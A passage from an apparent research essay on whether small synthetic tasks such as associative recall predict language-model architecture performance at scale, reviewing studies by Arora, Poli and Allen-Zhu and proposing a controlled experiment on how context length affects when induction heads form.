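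The usual test has one query, always in the same position, and a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues designed a version with several queries at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of length 64 at every prompt length tested, from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions passed 90% accuracy only if their vectors were at least as long as the prompt.

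The best defence of toy models here is that researchers could repair the test once real text had exposed the problem, and the repaired test pointed to an intervention. Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a gated-convolution model, applying it only to tokens that had already occurred in the text. As a control, they applied it to randomly chosen tokens instead. The table shows what share of the gap in loss on the recall tokens each change closed, calculated from the reported losses.

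| Where the model applies attention | About 160 million parameters | About 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that occurred earlier | 84% | 85% |
| Random tokens | 35% | None |

The control matters because any attention helped somewhat at the smaller size. Applying attention to repeated tokens helped far more at both sizes, so the evidence for the recall explanation is more than a correlation.

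Allen-Zhu found another test that was too easy, a popular one in which a model has to retrieve a "special magic number" hidden in a text. With 500 tokens of text, every model scored above 99%, although some recurrent models fell to 72.5% on the birth-year question at the same length. Unlike a birth year, the magic number stands out from the surrounding text, which gives the model a strong signal to remember it.

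### Do small tasks predict performance at scale?

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) directly tested the link between small tasks and language modelling in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They scored 21 small architectures on six artificial tasks, including recall, selective copying, compression and memorisation. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For Hyena, a gated-convolution architecture, and its successive improvements, higher average scores on the small tasks went with lower perplexity on text. The relation was linear at every computing budget, which is useful because training a model on the small tasks takes only minutes.

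The correlation was noisier across architecture families. For Mamba, a recurrent architecture, the comparison used only the original and one hybrid, and two points can show the direction of a relation but not whether it is linear. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, perhaps because the architectures scored almost the same on it. The ranking on text also depended on whether the models read tokens or single bytes. Transformers fell behind the alternatives on bytes, and one average score on the small tasks cannot predict both rankings.

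Allen-Zhu later used larger runs to check predictions from a different set of small tasks. The next table compares the main predictions with the results at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Prediction from models below 100 million parameters | Result in the larger models |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Higher benchmark average in all eight matched pairs |
| Canon layers help gated linear attention most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Gated linear attention gains most in training loss and Mamba2 least, but the benchmark order fails at 3 billion parameters |
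| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet | Benchmark averages within 0.3 points |
| Recurrent models are worse at retrieval | Confirmed with 500 or more tokens of unrelated text |
| Transformers learn retrieval in several steps faster | No answer, because nearly all models guess |

Allen-Zhu counts the second prediction as confirmed at every size. But at 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised Mamba2's benchmark average by 1.2 points, the same gain as for gated linear attention and more than the 0.5-point gain for Gated DeltaNet.

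The last row covers a two-step question. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing is right 33% of the time, and only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50%. Allen-Zhu concludes that web training cannot yet reveal the difference and that small tasks detect it better. This may be right, since Canon layers also showed no clear benefit in the earlier runs with 100 billion tokens. But if every null result is attributed to the experiment being too small, no result can refute the prediction.

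Independent runs would also help, because Allen-Zhu carried out both studies and the current version of the first already mentions preliminary results from the second. These checks concern which architecture performs better, so they do not show that small tasks predict when a circuit forms or how long a plateau lasts.

### How to set up a transfer test

To make a prediction refutable, researchers should write down beforehand what they will measure, how large an effect they expect and which result would count as a failure. They also need to say how small an effect the experiment can detect. Otherwise, if they find no effect, they cannot tell whether it is absent or just too small for the experiment to detect.

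Researchers should change one assumption at a time. A toy model and a language model may differ in their optimiser, inputs, initial weights, depth and loss. If a prediction fails when all five change together, researchers can't tell which change was responsible. Testing every combination takes 32 kinds of run. A smaller plan uses 12: the toy model, the realistic model, five versions of the toy model with one realistic feature each, and five versions of the realistic model with one simplification each. If changing an assumption affects the result in one group of five but not the other, its effect depends on the remaining assumptions.

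The plan should include a rival explanation and a measurement for which the two explanations predict different results. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows whether a difference exceeds the normal variation between runs. Suppose the time at which a circuit forms varies by about 20% between seeds. With five seeds in each of two conditions, researchers can reliably detect only a delay of more than roughly a third. With 20 seeds per condition, they can detect a delay of about 18%. They should also change the proposed cause directly, as Arora and colleagues did by adding attention where the model needed recall.

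### A test for longer contexts

We can apply these steps to the claim that longer contexts delay induction heads. The toy theories predict this delay, but Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite in models trained on text. In their training runs, a longer context also meant more tokens per update, more repeated word pairs and a shorter learning-rate warm-up.

Such confounds are hard to avoid. At the two smaller model sizes, Allen-Zhu trained the recurrent models with contexts three or four times as long as those of the transformers. At every size, the recurrent models also took two to three times as many updates, with smaller batches. Allen-Zhu argues that these differences favour the recurrent models and so cannot explain their poor retrieval. The same argument would not work here, because more tokens per update could hide the predicted delay.

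A cleaner test would build every training sequence from eight unrelated passages of 256 tokens and compute the loss only on the last passage. It would compare four attention masks, which would let each token attend to earlier tokens in its own passage alone, or also to tokens in the previous one, three or seven passages. A token in the last passage could then attend to about 130, 380, 900 or 1,900 tokens on average. All four conditions would use the same text, prediction targets, batch size, position numbers and learning-rate schedule.

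Researchers would count the updates until a head's prefix-matching score passes a fixed threshold, using the same short test sequences in every condition. The longest context is about 15 times the shortest, so the wait should be about 15 times as long under the proportional law of Wang and colleagues, 225 times as long under the quadratic law of Muşat and colleagues, and 9 times as long with the exponent of 0.80 that Zucchet and colleagues measured for a transformer trained with Adam. The researchers might decide in advance that the claim fails if the data rule out a delay of more than 15%. If the data are compatible with both a larger delay and no delay, the test is inconclusive and they would need to run more seeds.

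One remaining confound is that unrelated passages still share common pairs such as "of the", so a longer context would contain a few more useful repetitions. Choosing passages with little overlap would reduce this effect, and counting the pairs they still share would measure what remains. The extra text could also slow all learning, but then the model should learn bigrams later too. If only the induction head forms later, the explanation based on searching for the right token becomes more plausible.

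The intervention could follow Baherwani and colleagues, who added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. Here, the correct positions would be the tokens that the two layers of an induction circuit need to find. Because the bonus would itself raise the prefix-matching score, the researchers would instead measure how soon the model predicts repeated sequences correctly. If the search causes the delay, the four conditions should learn at nearly the same speed with the bonus. If the models with longer contexts still learn later, something other than the search is slowing them down.
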